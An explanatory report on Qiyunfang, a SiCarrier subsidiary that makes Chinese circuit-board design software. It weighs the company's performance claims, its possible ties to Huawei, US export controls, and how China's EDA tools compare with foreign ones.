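# Qiyunfang, the SiCarrier subsidiary, and its electronic design software

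## What is Qiyunfang, and who is behind it?

Qiyunfang (启云方) is a Chinese company that makes software for designing electronic circuit boards. Its parent is SiCarrier (新凯来), a Shenzhen group that builds chipmaking machines and is controlled by the city government. Qiyunfang came to public notice on 15 October 2025, when it released two programs at WeSemiBay (湾芯展), Shenzhen's annual semiconductor fair. Engineers use one to draw circuit schematics and the other to lay out printed circuit boards (PCBs), the layered boards whose copper tracks connect chips and other components. The company added a toolchain when the next fair opened on 14 October 2026. *湾芯展首发新品密集亮相 中国“芯”成果从实验室走向应用场* (刘 and 胡, 2026) calls it China's first system-level toolchain for electronic design.

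Qiyunfang's two programs are not for designing chips, though much of the foreign press covered their 2025 release as news about chip-design software, a field in which China depends heavily on American suppliers.

### Designing a chip and designing a board

Electronic design automation (EDA) is software that engineers use to design, simulate and check electronic circuits before manufacture. The term covers tools for everything from a single chip to a whole circuit board, and chip tools do quite different jobs from board tools.

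An AI accelerator card is a board that goes into a data-centre server to train or run AI models. Its main component is a processor with many billions of transistors. Engineers describe what the processor's circuit should do in a specialised programming language. Chip-design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), translates this description into a network of logic gates, places each gate on the silicon, routes the microscopic wires between them, and checks that signals arrive on time and that the factory can produce the shapes. The result is a layout, the geometric pattern from which the chip is manufactured. Every step must follow the rules of one particular manufacturing process, so the software supplier has to work closely with the chip factory.

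A processor needs power at a steady voltage, a clock signal and a connection to the rest of the server. The engineers who design its card provide these, treating the processor as a finished package with many pins. In a schematic program, they draw each component as a symbol and record which pins connect, but not where the components will sit on the board. The program turns the drawing into a netlist, a file that lists the connections. The engineers then load the netlist into a printed circuit board (PCB) program, where they place the components and route copper tracks through the board's layers, taking care that fast signals do not interfere with one another and that enough current reaches the processor. A board factory uses the resulting files to etch the copper and drill the holes.

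This second kind of software is board-level EDA, which Qiyunfang calls "electronic engineering EDA". Yuan Yi, who heads that business at Qiyunfang, told the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily at the launch that a chip goes onto a PCB, and the whole system works only when the chip is connected there to capacitors, resistors, inductors and other parts. He said his company's tools are for that step (罗, 2025, *热点回应丨国产EDA,到底带来怎样的惊喜*).

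Laying out a board for a fast processor is hard, and poor tools waste time and lead to failed prototypes. But board-level software, however good, cannot be used to design the processor itself.

### How the launch became a story about chips

Reuters' *China's Sicarrier unit unveils new chip design software, media reports* was published on the day of the launch and based on a report in The Paper, a Chinese state-backed outlet. In it, Pan and Goh described two products "for semiconductor designs" and added that EDA is crucial for drawing up the blueprints of sophisticated semiconductors. That is true of chip-design EDA, which Qiyunfang had not released. They also swapped the first two syllables of the company's name, spelling it "Yunqifang", so a search for English coverage needs both spellings.

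Trade sites went further. Semicon Leaders Asia's *China’s SiCarrier Launches New Chip Design Software to Boost Domestic Semiconductor Independence* (2025) described the tools as supporting "complex chip design" as well as PCB work. The headline of PCB Directory's *SiCarrier and Huawei Introduce New Proprietary EDA Software for Chip Manufacturing* (2025) wrongly presents the software as a chip manufacturing tool and Huawei as a partner in the launch, although the article itself correctly lists a schematic tool and a PCB tool. Within a day, China Daily's *Cutting-edge chip technology on display at expo* (2025) had accurately described the products in English as "a schematic design software and a PCB design software".

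Chinese coverage is partly responsible for the confusion over what Qiyunfang sells. The article by 罗 begins by describing EDA as the "mother of chips", the toolchain that turns abstract circuits into chip layouts ready for mass production. It then gives Yuan's account of components on a board without noting the change of subject, and next a dean at a Shenzhen university describes EDA as the "brain" of chip design. A hurried reader would conclude that Qiyunfang had built a rival to the software used to design processors. The term "schematic software" could also, in principle, mean a chip tool, because designers of analogue chips draw schematics too. The pairing with a PCB program and Yuan's own explanation show that Qiyunfang sells software for designing circuit boards.

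### The company and its managers

Qiyunfang is probably a Wuhan company with a Shenzhen owner. China Daily calls it Wuhan Qiyunfang Technology, and Chinese company names normally begin with the place of registration. *新凯来,不止光刻机* (2025), from the electronics trade site EEFocus, also places it in Wuhan. This would fit the structure of the SiCarrier group, which has research branches in Shanghai, Wuhan and Beijing, according to *新凯来将亮相2026湾芯展 半导体装备赛道再引关注* (刘, 2026).

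The best available guess for Qiyunfang's founding date is 2023, when SiCarrier set up research entities for EDA software and other fields, according to EEFocus's timeline of the parent group. The timeline entry does not name Qiyunfang. China Daily, EEFocus and Shenzhen's local press all treat the company as part of SiCarrier, but none of them gives the size of SiCarrier's stake, and the launch coverage includes no breakdown of shareholders. It is unclear whether managers or outside investors also hold shares.

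EEFocus adds that Qiyunfang works on industrial-control software, which runs factory machines, as well as EDA. The same article lists control software among the things SiCarrier wants to be able to make itself. Qiyunfang may therefore be writing software for its parent's equipment as well as design tools for outside customers, which would partly explain why a maker of chip-factory machines owns a design-software company.

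Yuan Yi is president of the "electronic engineering EDA" business unit, another sign that the company probably has other units. He was the firm's spokesman at the 2025 launch, and most of what the public knows about the products comes from him.

### SiCarrier and Shenzhen's money

Qiyunfang's parent, Shenzhen SiCarrier Technologies, was founded in August 2021. According to EEFocus, the group added a company for industrial machinery in 2022, and in 2024 it raised the parent's registered capital to 1.5 billion yuan and had roughly 1 billion yuan in revenue. It made its first big public appearance in March 2025 at the SEMICON China trade show in Shanghai, where it presented 31 machines in six categories. The machines etch silicon wafers, deposit thin films on them, heat them and inspect the results. By September 2025 the group had orders worth more than 1.7 billion yuan, and its customers included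 SMIC, Yangtze Memory and Hua Hong, which are among China's largest chipmakers.

The Shenzhen city government controls SiCarrier through Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a municipal investment company that 刘 reports has the controlling stake. EEFocus found from the shareholding structure that the ultimate controller is the city's State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees Shenzhen's holdings in companies. Pan and Goh wrote that the city government owns SiCarrier, but "controls" is safer because neither 刘 nor EEFocus gives percentages, and a controlling shareholder can have minority partners.

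Shenzhen has promoted SiCarrier's products as well as investing in the group. Five days before the 2025 fair, Guo Ziping, the director of the city's Development and Reform Commission, which plans its economy, promised "unexpected surprises" from SiCarrier's subsidiaries at a press conference. Qiyunfang's programs were one of them. An official in charge of industrial policy was in effect advertising a product launch by a company that the city controls, which is a reason to be cautious when Chinese state media praise the result. EEFocus argues that state backing has settled whether anyone would dare to invest in SiCarrier, and that the group now has to prove itself on working production lines. The same presumably goes for Qiyunfang, which can spend years winning engineers over from foreign tools if the city stays patient.

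The other surprise came from a sister company, Wanliyan (万里眼, or LongSight in English), which makes oscilloscopes, instruments that show how a signal's voltage changes over time. At the same fair it presented one with a bandwidth of 90 gigahertz. Caixin's *China Debuts Ultrafast Oscilloscope in Drive to Break Tech Barriers* (2025) quotes Wanliyan's chief executive, Liu Sang, as saying that it has five times the performance of earlier Chinese models. In September 2026 Wanliyan presented three more test instruments, including a 110-gigahertz network analyser, which measures how well components and cables carry high-frequency signals. The two subsidiaries' products complement each other, because an engineer who has laid out a fast board in a PCB program needs an instrument of this kind to check whether the signals on the manufactured board are clean.

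Other companies in the group work on precision optics and on photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories use to print patterns on wafers. EEFocus sees the group as a deliberate attempt to own each layer of the supply chain, from materials to software, with Qiyunfang providing the software.

### The link to Huawei

Nearly every foreign report on the launch connects SiCarrier with Huawei, the Shenzhen telecommunications and chip-design company that has been a main target of US sanctions, but the wording varies. Pan and Goh describe SiCarrier as a company "with close links to Huawei". Li calls it "closely linked" in *SiCarrier builds a new semiconductor arsenal*, published in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. TrendForce's *SiCarrier Subsidiaries Reportedly Launch China’s Fully Independent EDA, 3nm Test Equipment* (2025) uses the more cautious "reportedly linked". PCB Directory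 describes the link as a collaboration.

Repetition of this sort is weak evidence, since news outlets often copy such phrases from one another. Better evidence would be patents that the two companies hold together, engineers who moved from one to the other, or a joint development contract. Pan and Goh mention none of these and quote neither company on the subject. The reported chain of ownership doesn't support the case either, because it leads to the city and does not include Huawei. The two companies could still work closely together without shared ownership. They have obvious reasons to do so, since they are in the same city and one designs advanced chips under sanctions while the other builds the machines to make them.

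EEFocus is the most sceptical of the accounts. It treats as rumour the stories that SiCarrier is working closely with Huawei to build extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. It notes that SiCarrier has never officially acknowledged having a lithography business and has never shown such a machine at trade shows. SiCarrier could still have ties to Huawei even if the lithography story is false. Those ties are widely reported and plausible, but the launch coverage does not document them. There is even less evidence linking Qiyunfang itself to Huawei, because these reports describe its parent.

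### Huawei Cloud's own board-design tool

Another reason to suspect a connection is that Huawei had its own board-level EDA before Qiyunfang released anything. Its cloud-computing arm, Huawei Cloud (华为云), sold a service called CraftArts pEDA. The product description, 华为云's *板级 EDA 工具链云服务* (2024), is dated 31 January 2024, and a first edition came out in July 2023. A user manual from 华为云 (2024) has the same January date.

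Huawei Cloud planned for the service to cover schematic design, board layout, simulation and preparation for assembly, but at that point it offered only schematic design. Engineers worked in a web browser, and in the more expensive edition several of them could edit one schematic at the same time. For layout, the tool could export its netlists in the formats of established foreign programs, including Allegro, from the American company Cadence. It could also link to Allegro directly, so that selecting a part in one program highlighted it in the other. Huawei had used the schematic tool throughout the company for more than two years, and according to 华为云, at least ten thousand hardware specialists had worked with it.

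The resemblance to Qiyunfang's products is clear, since both companies work on the same kind of EDA and advertise simultaneous editing as a main advantage. Yuan also told Luo that more than 20,000 engineers had already tried Qiyunfang's programs and responded well, although the company was only just announcing them. Huawei is one of the few organisations that employ that many hardware engineers, and an internal Huawei tool under a new owner would explain the figure.

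This is still a guess, because no available source shows that Qiyunfang's software descends from Huawei's. Huawei Cloud's product description mentions neither Qiyunfang nor SiCarrier, and the reports on Qiyunfang's launch that discuss its products in any detail do not mention CraftArts pEDA. The similarities also have other possible explanations. Simultaneous editing is an obvious feature to offer large hardware teams, and the 20,000 engineers could work for several customers. Qiyunfang offered a PCB layout program in October 2025, but Huawei Cloud offered none in January 2024, so at least that half of Qiyunfang's product has no published Huawei predecessor.

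Huawei's tool saves schematics in its own .eds format and keeps its projects and component symbols in pEDA files. If Qiyunfang's schematic program opened those files without conversion, the two tools would be much more likely to share an origin. Software copyright registrations or a licence agreement between the two companies would settle the question.

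## What do its tools do, and how well are the claims supported?

Qiyunfang's two 2025 programs cover the central steps in designing a circuit board. The launch coverage includes no independent tests of the programs and no named customers.

### From schematic to factory

Engineers start a board project by working out what the product must do, sketching a block diagram and choosing the main components. They draw the schematic next, according to teaching slides from eetree.cn, a Chinese electronics site. Each component's symbol has a reference number, such as R12 for a resistor, and the schematic for a large board can run to dozens of pages. Engineers often save circuits they use repeatedly, such as power supplies, as blocks for later designs.

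The schematic program checks the drawing for mistakes such as a connection that leads nowhere. It then produces the netlist and a bill of materials, which lists the parts to buy.

In the layout program, engineers first set constraints, including the board's outline, the number of layers, the minimum gap between tracks and the maximum length of a fast connection. Then they place the parts. On an AI accelerator card, the capacitors that steady the processor's supply voltage have to sit very close to its power pins. Poor placement can make the next step, routing, almost impossible.

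Routing means drawing the copper tracks. Two tracks on the same layer cannot cross without causing a short circuit, so complex boards have many layers. Some layers carry signals, and others are nearly unbroken sheets of copper for power and ground. Vias, small holes lined with copper, connect tracks on different layers. A through via runs the whole depth of the board, a blind via starts at the surface and stops inside, and a buried via joins inner layers only.

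The program then checks every track and hole against the factory's manufacturing limits. A board can pass this check and still fail, because fast signals reflect where a track changes shape and leak into neighbouring tracks. Engineers simulate these effects, along with heat and voltage loss across the board. Finally, they export files for the factory specifying the pattern of each copper layer, the drilling positions, the insulating coating and the printed labels.

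Qiyunfang's schematic program covers the first part of this work, and its PCB program covers placement and routing. Both must include some rule checking to be usable. It is less clear whether the 2025 programs simulate signal quality. 罗 reports that they are first-class at large and very complex designs, parallel work and "intelligent assistance", and that they run on several Chinese operating systems and databases, but does not mention simulation. Its absence would be a serious gap for fast boards, and customers would have to use another company's software to fill it.

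### Many engineers on one design

Qiyunfang promotes simultaneous editing more than any other feature. According to Yuan Yi, up to 100 engineers can work on one schematic at once, and up to 20 on one board. Without it, engineers take turns with the file, or a lead engineer splits the design and rejoins the pieces later.

When engineers work on the same design at the same time, their changes can conflict. For example, one engineer might rename a power connection on page 3 of a schematic while a colleague on page 40 attaches a new chip to it under the old name. Both pages look right, but the chip has no power. On a board, two people might route different tracks through the same narrow gap.

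Software can prevent this by locking whatever part of the design somebody is editing, which is safe but makes other people wait. It can also accept everyone's changes immediately and flag the ones that clash. Huawei Cloud's schematic tool combines several methods. According to its product description, it merges changes in real time, and the user manual covers setting each designer's permissions, locking a project and restoring a backup. The tool also keeps a permanent record of users' main actions that nobody can delete, according to Huawei Cloud's FAQ.

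The launch coverage does not explain how Qiyunfang's programs handle conflicts between users. This matters to a buyer with a big team because the limits of 100 people on a schematic and 20 on a board show only how many can connect, not how many can work without interfering with each other. The lower limit for boards makes sense, since engineers can divide a schematic by page, but everyone laying out a board competes for the same space.

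### Do foreign tools work serially?

Yuan told Luo that engineers using foreign board-design software basically work one after another, and presented parallel work as Qiyunfang's innovation. Huawei Cloud had made a similar sales argument in January 2024, writing that traditional schematic programs did not allow parallel design.

This is wrong about Xpedition, Siemens' high-end board software. In Siemens' *Speeding time-to-market with a comprehensive and tightly integrated design and verification process*, the Shanghai car-electronics company Nobo Automotive Technology describes using Xpedition's teamwork feature to let several people collaborate on schematics and PCBs. Because this is a vendor's case study, it is poor evidence of how well the feature works, but good evidence that the feature exists and that a Chinese customer has used it. Cadence also sells Symphony, an add-on for its Allegro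 layout program that lets several designers edit one board at once.

Yuan's description fits Altium Designer better. Altium advertises "local design, cloud collaboration" for individuals and small teams. Engineers design on their own computers, and the online service ties revisions, comments and component data to the current version. That stops people from working on outdated files, but it is not the same as two engineers editing one board at the same time.

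Yuan may have been thinking of the tools most Chinese engineers know. eetree.cn's *PCB设计工具相关资源*, a guide from around 2019, calls Altium Designer the most popular board-design tool in China and reports that PADS, a Siemens product, has many corporate users there. It skips Xpedition because relatively few people in China use it. Simultaneous editing could be a real improvement for a team used to sharing Altium files. A team moving from Xpedition would want to know whether Qiyunfang's version handles large groups better, but Yuan gave no comparison.

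### The performance figures

At the launch, Yuan said that the products perform 30% better than an industry benchmark, that parallel design shortens hardware development by 40%, and that intelligent assistance raises the first-version success rate by 30%. Hsiao's (2025) *Subsidiary of China's SiCarrier launches home-grown EDA software at SEMiBAY 2025* and TrendForce's report soon repeated the first two figures in English. Both relied on Chinese media accounts of the launch, so neither independently confirms the figures.

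#### Performance 30% above a benchmark

Yuan did not say which product he used as the benchmark or what he measured. "Performance" could mean how fast a program opens a large design, how many connections it can handle before it slows down, or how quickly it routes a board automatically. The benchmark could be Allegro, Altium Designer or something weaker, and a 30% lead would mean something different in each case.

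In the same article, Yuan also said the products performed on a par with those of the international giants, which makes the figure harder to interpret. If the benchmark was one of the giants' programs, Qiyunfang's tools cannot be both level with it and 30% better on every task. The 30% may apply only to certain tasks, as TrendForce's wording, "key electronic circuit design metrics", suggests. Anyone with licences could settle this by timing the same tasks on the same large board in each program.

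#### Hardware development time cut by 40%

Yuan attributed this saving specifically to parallel design, which makes it possible to work out what the claim requires. As an illustration, suppose that one engineer used to do all the work on a project, and that 20 people can now share part of it perfectly. If that part took a fraction *p* of the original time, the new time is:

(1 − *p*) + *p*/20

For a 40% cut, this must equal 0.6, so *p* is 0.4/0.95, or about 42%. With five people sharing the work, the parallel part would have to be 50% of the original time, and with two people 80%.

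Real teams need more than that, because people wait for each other and have to agree on changes. Simultaneous editing also doesn't speed up other parts of hardware development, such as ordering parts and manufacturing and testing prototypes. If drawing and layout take 30% of a project's time, adding engineers to those tasks cannot shorten the project by 40%. The claim is plausible for a company where one engineer used to do a long design job alone, but much less plausible for one that already divides its boards among a team. Yuan did not say which kind of company he was comparing.

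#### First-version success up 30%

The first-version success rate is the share of designs whose first manufactured version works without a redesign. It matters to hardware companies because each new version costs money and can add weeks to a project. "Up 30%" could mean a relative increase of 30% or a rise of 30 percentage points, and Yuan gave no starting rate.

If a company's boards work first time in 50% of cases, a relative rise of 30% would bring that rate to 65%, while a rise of 30 percentage points would bring it to 80%. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of versions per product is 1 divided by the success rate. The company would go from 2 versions to about 1.5 with the relative rise, or 1.25 with the percentage-point rise. In practice, a second attempt is more likely to work than the first because the engineers have found some of the faults, so the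 savings would probably be smaller.

The figure also cannot apply to every company, because one that already gets 80% of its boards right the first time cannot improve by 30% on either reading. Yuan must have been describing less successful teams or unusually hard boards, unless the number was only a rough estimate.

### 20,000 engineers and "full replacement"

Yuan's claim about 20,000 engineers became stronger as others repeated it. 罗 wrote that the engineers had tested the programs, which Yuan said were already in commercial use. TrendForce reported that more than 20,000 engineers were "currently using" the tools, and Hsiao reported that the same number had "adopted" them. Testing a program can take an afternoon and doesn't show that a company has adopted it, which requires its engineers to rely on it for products the company sells.

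None of these reports names an employer of the 20,000 engineers or gives the number of paid licences. If most of them work for one large organisation, such as Huawei, the figure would still show that the software can support serious work, but it would be much weaker evidence that other companies choose to buy it.

Yuan's boldest claim was that the software can fully replace foreign products. To do so, it would have to draw schematics and lay out boards, and also let a company open its old designs, keep its library of component symbols and footprints, simulate fast signals and send files that its usual factory accepts. Huawei Cloud offered to convert projects and symbol libraries from Altium Designer and from OrCAD, Cadence's schematic tool. A company with ten years of old boards could hardly switch without such a service. Qiyunfang may offer one, but Yuan did not mention it in the interview.

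The most favourable outside opinion comes from Ge Renbei, who is in charge of industrialisation at the microelectronics school of the Shenzhen University of Advanced Technology. He told 罗 that the two programs have functions previously found only in comparable high-end foreign products. This is some evidence for the company's claims, since Ge does not work for Qiyunfang and his comparison is fairly specific. But he was comparing functions, not speed or reliability, and the article does not report that he tested the software. His comment is also hard to reconcile with Yuan's account of parallel design. If the best foreign products already had Qiyunfang's main features, the company has caught up with them rather than overtaken them.

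### The 2026 toolchain

Qiyunfang's release at the October 2026 fair is even less well documented. 刘 and 胡 confirm that the company launched a "system-level electronic design toolchain" at the opening ceremony, but don't list its programs or give performance figures.

金融界's *2026湾芯展深圳开幕，Chip 2025中国芯片科学十大进展发布* (2026) reports that Qiyunfang's chief executive, Su Liqing, said the toolchain shortens the design cycle for electronic systems by 20% and raises first-version success by 30%. According to a notice on the article, AI generated it from third-party data. The launch is certain, but the two figures and their attribution to Su need confirmation from the company or a reporter who heard the speech.

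"System-level" usually means that engineers can design and check several parts of a product together, such as a chip's package, the board beneath it and the cooling. It could also mean only that Qiyunfang has connected its schematic and PCB programs to simulation and manufacturing tools. The second meaning seems more likely, because those tools were the obvious gaps in its software in 2025 and Huawei Cloud had planned the same combination for its own service.

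Even if Su's numbers are accurate, they are hard to combine with Yuan's. If Su's 20% saving in development time comes on top of Yuan's 40%, a project that once took 100 days would take 48. If both savings are measured from the same starting point, the new toolchain saves less than Yuan claimed for the old programs. The 30% rise in first-version success matches the 2025 figure and may be the same claim. Two successive 30% rises, each relative to the previous rate, would require an original success rate below about 59%.

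### Xiaolongxia, the agent-security product

金融界 also reports that Qiyunfang planned to release Xiaolongxia (小笼虾), a security product for AI agents, on the second day of the 2026 fair. An AI agent is a program that carries out computer tasks by itself, such as writing code or sending emails.

The name "Xiaolongxia" is a pun: it sounds the same as the Chinese word for crayfish, but its middle character means a cage or a steamer basket. *谁来给爆火的“龙虾”系上安全带* (崔, 2026) explains that Chinese users call the popular open-source agent OpenClaw "the lobster" after its red logo. The article also describes growing worries about whether such agents can be trusted or controlled, and reports a warning from China's patent office about using them to write patent applications. The name therefore suggests keeping the lobster in a cage.

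金融界 calls Xiaolongxia a security "solution" but does not describe its contents. Products of this type typically restrict the files and websites an agent can reach, ask a person to approve risky actions and keep a record of what the agent did. It is not known whether Xiaolongxia does any of this. It may also be unrelated to circuit design. PCB Directory, which describes Qiyunfang as wholly owned by SiCarrier, found that the company's website lists cybersecurity consulting and factory-management systems among its services, and the new product would fit with those. A hardware company could still use it alongside the design tools, since an agent with access to an unreleased board design could leak the design.

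### Rival board-design tools

Qiyunfang's competitors are also adding agents to their software. The closest Chinese rival is UniVista (合见工软), a Shanghai company that sells both chip-design and board-level tools. On 1 September 2026 it released Archer AI+, which it calls an "AI-native" platform for designing electronic systems, as part of a range of agents that also covers its PCB tools. 紫牛新闻's *合见工软发布下一代EDA智能体及三维设计产品* (2026) gives no speed or accuracy figures for Archer AI+, so any advantage over Qiyunfang's tools is just as hard to measure. But the release weakens the idea that Qiyunfang is the only company offering Chinese companies a system-level alternative.

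Another Chinese company, Xpeedic (芯和半导体), focuses on simulating chips and the systems around them. At the end of October 2026 it added AgentEvo, a platform for AI agents, according to 界面新闻's *芯和半导体发布EDA2027版本，AI for EDA走向平台化* (2026). EasyEDA, a simpler tool, offers free schematic and PCB design with online team collaboration, and users can order the finished boards from the software.

Cadence has published much more about its own agent. In July 2026 it released AuraStack, which runs on the Allegro platform and covers planning, placement, routing, manufacturability checks, and simulation of signals, heat and mechanical stress. In an announcement carried by e-works as *Cadence推出AuraStack AI Super Agent，全球首个用于PCB和先进封装的代理AI平台*, Cadence claims that AuraStack halves the time to market and makes designers 15 times as productive. These round numbers are no better supported than Yuan's. In October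 Cadence followed up with Maestro, a family of specialised AI models for its chip and system design agents (Hsiao, 2026, *Cadence bets on its own chip design AI models as Synopsys*).

By contrast, Cadence's announcement names companies that work with its tools, including Nvidia and Schneider Electric, and quotes their managers. The head of electronics at the car-parts maker Hella says placing 300 components used to take four days and now takes four minutes with AI assistance. His claim comes from a Cadence press release and covers only one step in designing a board, but a competitor or customer could try to reproduce the result because he gave the task, its size and the time before and after.

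Qiyunfang could publish a result like that for its own software without revealing secrets. Until it does, a hardware company considering a switch would do best to run its own trial, ideally by redesigning an old board whose faults its engineers already know.

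## How far does Qiyunfang help China replace American and European design software?

China has the most trouble replacing foreign chip-design software, and Qiyunfang's board-design programs do not reduce that dependence. Chinese board-design software matters most to companies that can no longer buy American equivalents because of US export controls.

### What the foreign suppliers sell

Three companies dominate the EDA market: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is based in Oregon and owned by the German group Siemens. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* puts their worldwide shares at 31%, 30% and 13%, a total of 74%, and their combined share in China above 80%. *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*, by the Galaxy Securities analysts 吴 and 胡 (2025), also gives 74% worldwide, and Caixin's summary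 is consistent with that at "over 70%". *EDA Market Primer*, by Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), gives a figure above 85%, but that includes Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in 2025. The rest of the difference is probably due to different definitions of EDA.

All these figures combine chip and board software, so they do not measure how much China depends on foreign board tools. Synopsys has no major program for drawing schematics or laying out PCBs, although it gained board simulation software when it bought Ansys. Cadence sells Allegro and OrCAD, and Siemens sells Xpedition and PADS. Altium Designer, which is popular in China, belongs to the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, which bought Altium in 2024. If every board designer in China switched to Qiyunfang, Synopsys would lose little business, and Cadence and Siemens would keep their Chinese customers for chip tools.

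Chinese suppliers are still small. 吴 and 胡 expect the Chinese EDA market to grow by 20% to 22.2 billion yuan in 2026, which implies about 18.5 billion yuan in 2025. Empyrean (华大九天), China's largest EDA company, had revenue of 1.32 billion yuan in 2025, according to *韬定律与EDA国产化的主心骨* (2026) from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). That is about 7% of the market.

### Which US controls cover board software?

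The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation anything that US export regulations cover, including board software. The *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, from Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes EDA as software for designing both chips and printed circuit boards. It applies the licence requirement even to EAR99 products, which are not on the control list.

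According to the order, gaps in Cadence's systems let Huawei and two other companies download its software after they were listed, but the companies did not receive the licence keys for most of it. A key is a code that unlocks a program, often for a limited period, so a customer cut off from its supplier may eventually be unable to use software it already has. In December 2024 the US government explained how its controls apply to such keys, according to the law firm Covington (2024).

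A narrower rule followed in August 2022, restricting EDA software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their most advanced processes. In these transistors, the electrode that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The rule does not affect ordinary circuit-board design software, which does not deal with the transistors inside a processor.

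The Bureau of Industry and Security added SiCarrier to the Entity List on 2 December 2024. Its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) cites a significant risk that SiCarrier would contribute to Huawei's efforts to help China make its own advanced chips. SiCarrier needs a licence for everything covered by the export regulations, again including board software, and the Bureau refuses by default. A company that builds chipmaking machines needs that software to design their control electronics. If SiCarrier began its EDA work in 2023, the listing cannot have been the original motive, but it gave the group a strong reason to use its own tools. The same notice added Empyrean, which therefore faces the same barrier to buying American products.

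A third-party copy of the entry, *Shenzhen SiCarrier Technologies Co., Ltd*, lists "Huawei Starlight Department" as one of SiCarrier's other names. If the copy is accurate, US officials believe that SiCarrier is or was part of Huawei. That claim is more specific than the "close links" described in press reports, but the listing does not prove it.

In 2025 the Bureau briefly restricted sales to the whole country. On 23 May it told Cadence that supplying EDA software and technology in control classes 3D991 and 3E991 to anyone in China now required a licence because of the risk of military use, according to a Cadence filing quoted by TipRanks. Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) instead describes the ban as a response to Beijing's delays in approving rare earth exports. That explanation fits better with how the ban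 ended, since the Bureau withdrew the requirement on 2 July while the two governments were carrying out a trade deal, as Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) reports. Siemens told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that it then restored full access for its Chinese customers.

Whether board designers lost access to any software in those 40 days depends on how each supplier classified its products. According to the Bureau's order, some of Cadence's EDA software falls under 3D991 and some under EAR99. Of these, the May letter covered only the 3D991 software, so Cadence could still have sold a PCB program classified as EAR99 to most Chinese companies. The suppliers did not mention PCB programs in their statements.

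When Qiyunfang released its tools that October, a much broader ban seemed possible. Pan and Goh noted that President Trump had just threatened controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November, which would presumably have included board tools. He and Xi Jinping then agreed a truce, and the controls never took effect. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware still described the EDA restrictions as lifted.

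Qiyunfang is not among the companies that the Bureau added to the Entity List in December 2024, but another rule could affect it. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026. If the suspension ended on schedule and SiCarrier owns all of Qiyunfang, as PCB Directory reported, Qiyunfang now needs a licence for any American software or components it uses.

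### Chinese tools for designing a chip

Designing a processor without foreign software requires a good Chinese program for every step, and the available programs vary a lot in quality.

Engineers first simulate the circuit, running their description of it on a computer to see whether it behaves as intended. Chinese suppliers are doing well in simulation. UniVista, Qiyunfang's rival in board tools, sells a simulator called UVS+ and a debugger called UVD+. Guancha reports that at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, the number of people using a Chinese simulator rose 16-fold within a year, and that the simulator is now faster than the benchmark tool. HiSilicon runs it on Huawei's Kunpeng processors, which account for some of the speed gain, so other companies might see a smaller gain.

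Synthesis turns the description into logic gates. A good program finds an arrangement that is small, fast and power-efficient. UniVista's synthesis program is UVSYN. According to 环球网 (2026), UniVista's AI agent can run UVSYN in a loop with the simulator and debugger, writing a design, checking it and correcting the errors. This automates the work, but it isn't evidence that UVSYN produces circuits as good as those from Synopsys's long-established Design Compiler.

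The gap is probably widest in placement and routing, where the software must arrange and connect billions of transistors while keeping signals on time. According to Tom's Hardware, no Chinese supplier has a full digital design flow that can compete with the foreign ones on advanced processes. In September 2026 UniVista released NodeClosure, which helps designs meet their targets on advanced Chinese processes, and 3DIC Designer, which places circuits across stacked layers. 快科技's *国产EDA再突破！国内首款三维芯片物理设计工具发布* (2026) reports UniVista's claim that 3DIC Designer can handle designs with a billion gates. Both products are too new to have much of a track record.

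An extraction program then calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wires, which determine how much each wire delays a signal. The leading Chinese product in Huawei's work is GloryEX, from the Hangzhou company Phlexing (行芯科技). Chinese extraction software has had reliability problems. Guancha reports that the suppliers' own tests and HiSilicon's final check on its confidential past designs together caught only 65.2% of the faults, so HiSilicon's engineers ran into about a third of them. After an outside team added another round of tests, only 3.1% of faults got through.

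The next checks are on power and timing. Phlexing's GloryBolt tests whether the wiring can deliver steady power throughout the chip. The extra tests at HiSilicon cut the share of faults in Chinese power-checking tools that reached engineers from about 40% to 3.7%. Timing analysis adds up the delays along each path to confirm that signals arrive before the next clock tick. Empyrean sells timing software, but designers and factories generally trust Synopsys's PrimeTime for final approval. A rival tool would need a long record of correctly predicting the speed at which chips ran.

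Physical verification, the last step, checks the layout against the factory's rules and the intended circuit. A Chinese broker's report, *EDA：断供背景下国产替代曙光已现* (2025), rates Empyrean's Argus above Siemens' Calibre and says Samsung has certified it. Brokers tend to be generous about industries whose shares they recommend, so Samsung's certification is stronger evidence of Argus's quality than the broker's rating.

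The same report finds that Chinese suppliers have many separate tools but no complete flow, and describes compatibility with process design kits as a long-term problem. These kits contain the models and rules that describe a factory's process to the design software. EDA suppliers help chip factories prepare and test the kits, so a supplier that already works with a factory has a head start on each new process. 汉鼎智库咨询's *EDA：芯片设计的“隐形大脑”，AI 与国产替代如何改写格局* (2026) attributes the three giants' market share mainly to such ties with TSMC, Samsung and other leading factories.

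Empyrean is trying to fill the gaps by buying companies. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) reports that its latest deals target verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation. On 13 November 2026, Empyrean and the Greater Bay Area Fund also announced HyperS2C, a merger involving the EDA company HyperSilicon. DIGITIMES's *News tagged EDA* (2026) puts the backing at US$75 million. By comparison, Synopsys paid about US$35 billion for Ansys.

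### Huawei's chain of Chinese tools

Huawei is trying to connect these separate programs into a working flow, but its chip plans make that harder. It cannot get the machines that print the smallest transistors, so it wants to make chips faster by shortening the time signals take to travel. It calls this the τ (tau) law, after the symbol for a circuit's time constant. One technique, LogicFolding, splits the logic of a single chip across stacked layers, so that gates that would be far apart on a flat chip can sit one above the other. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

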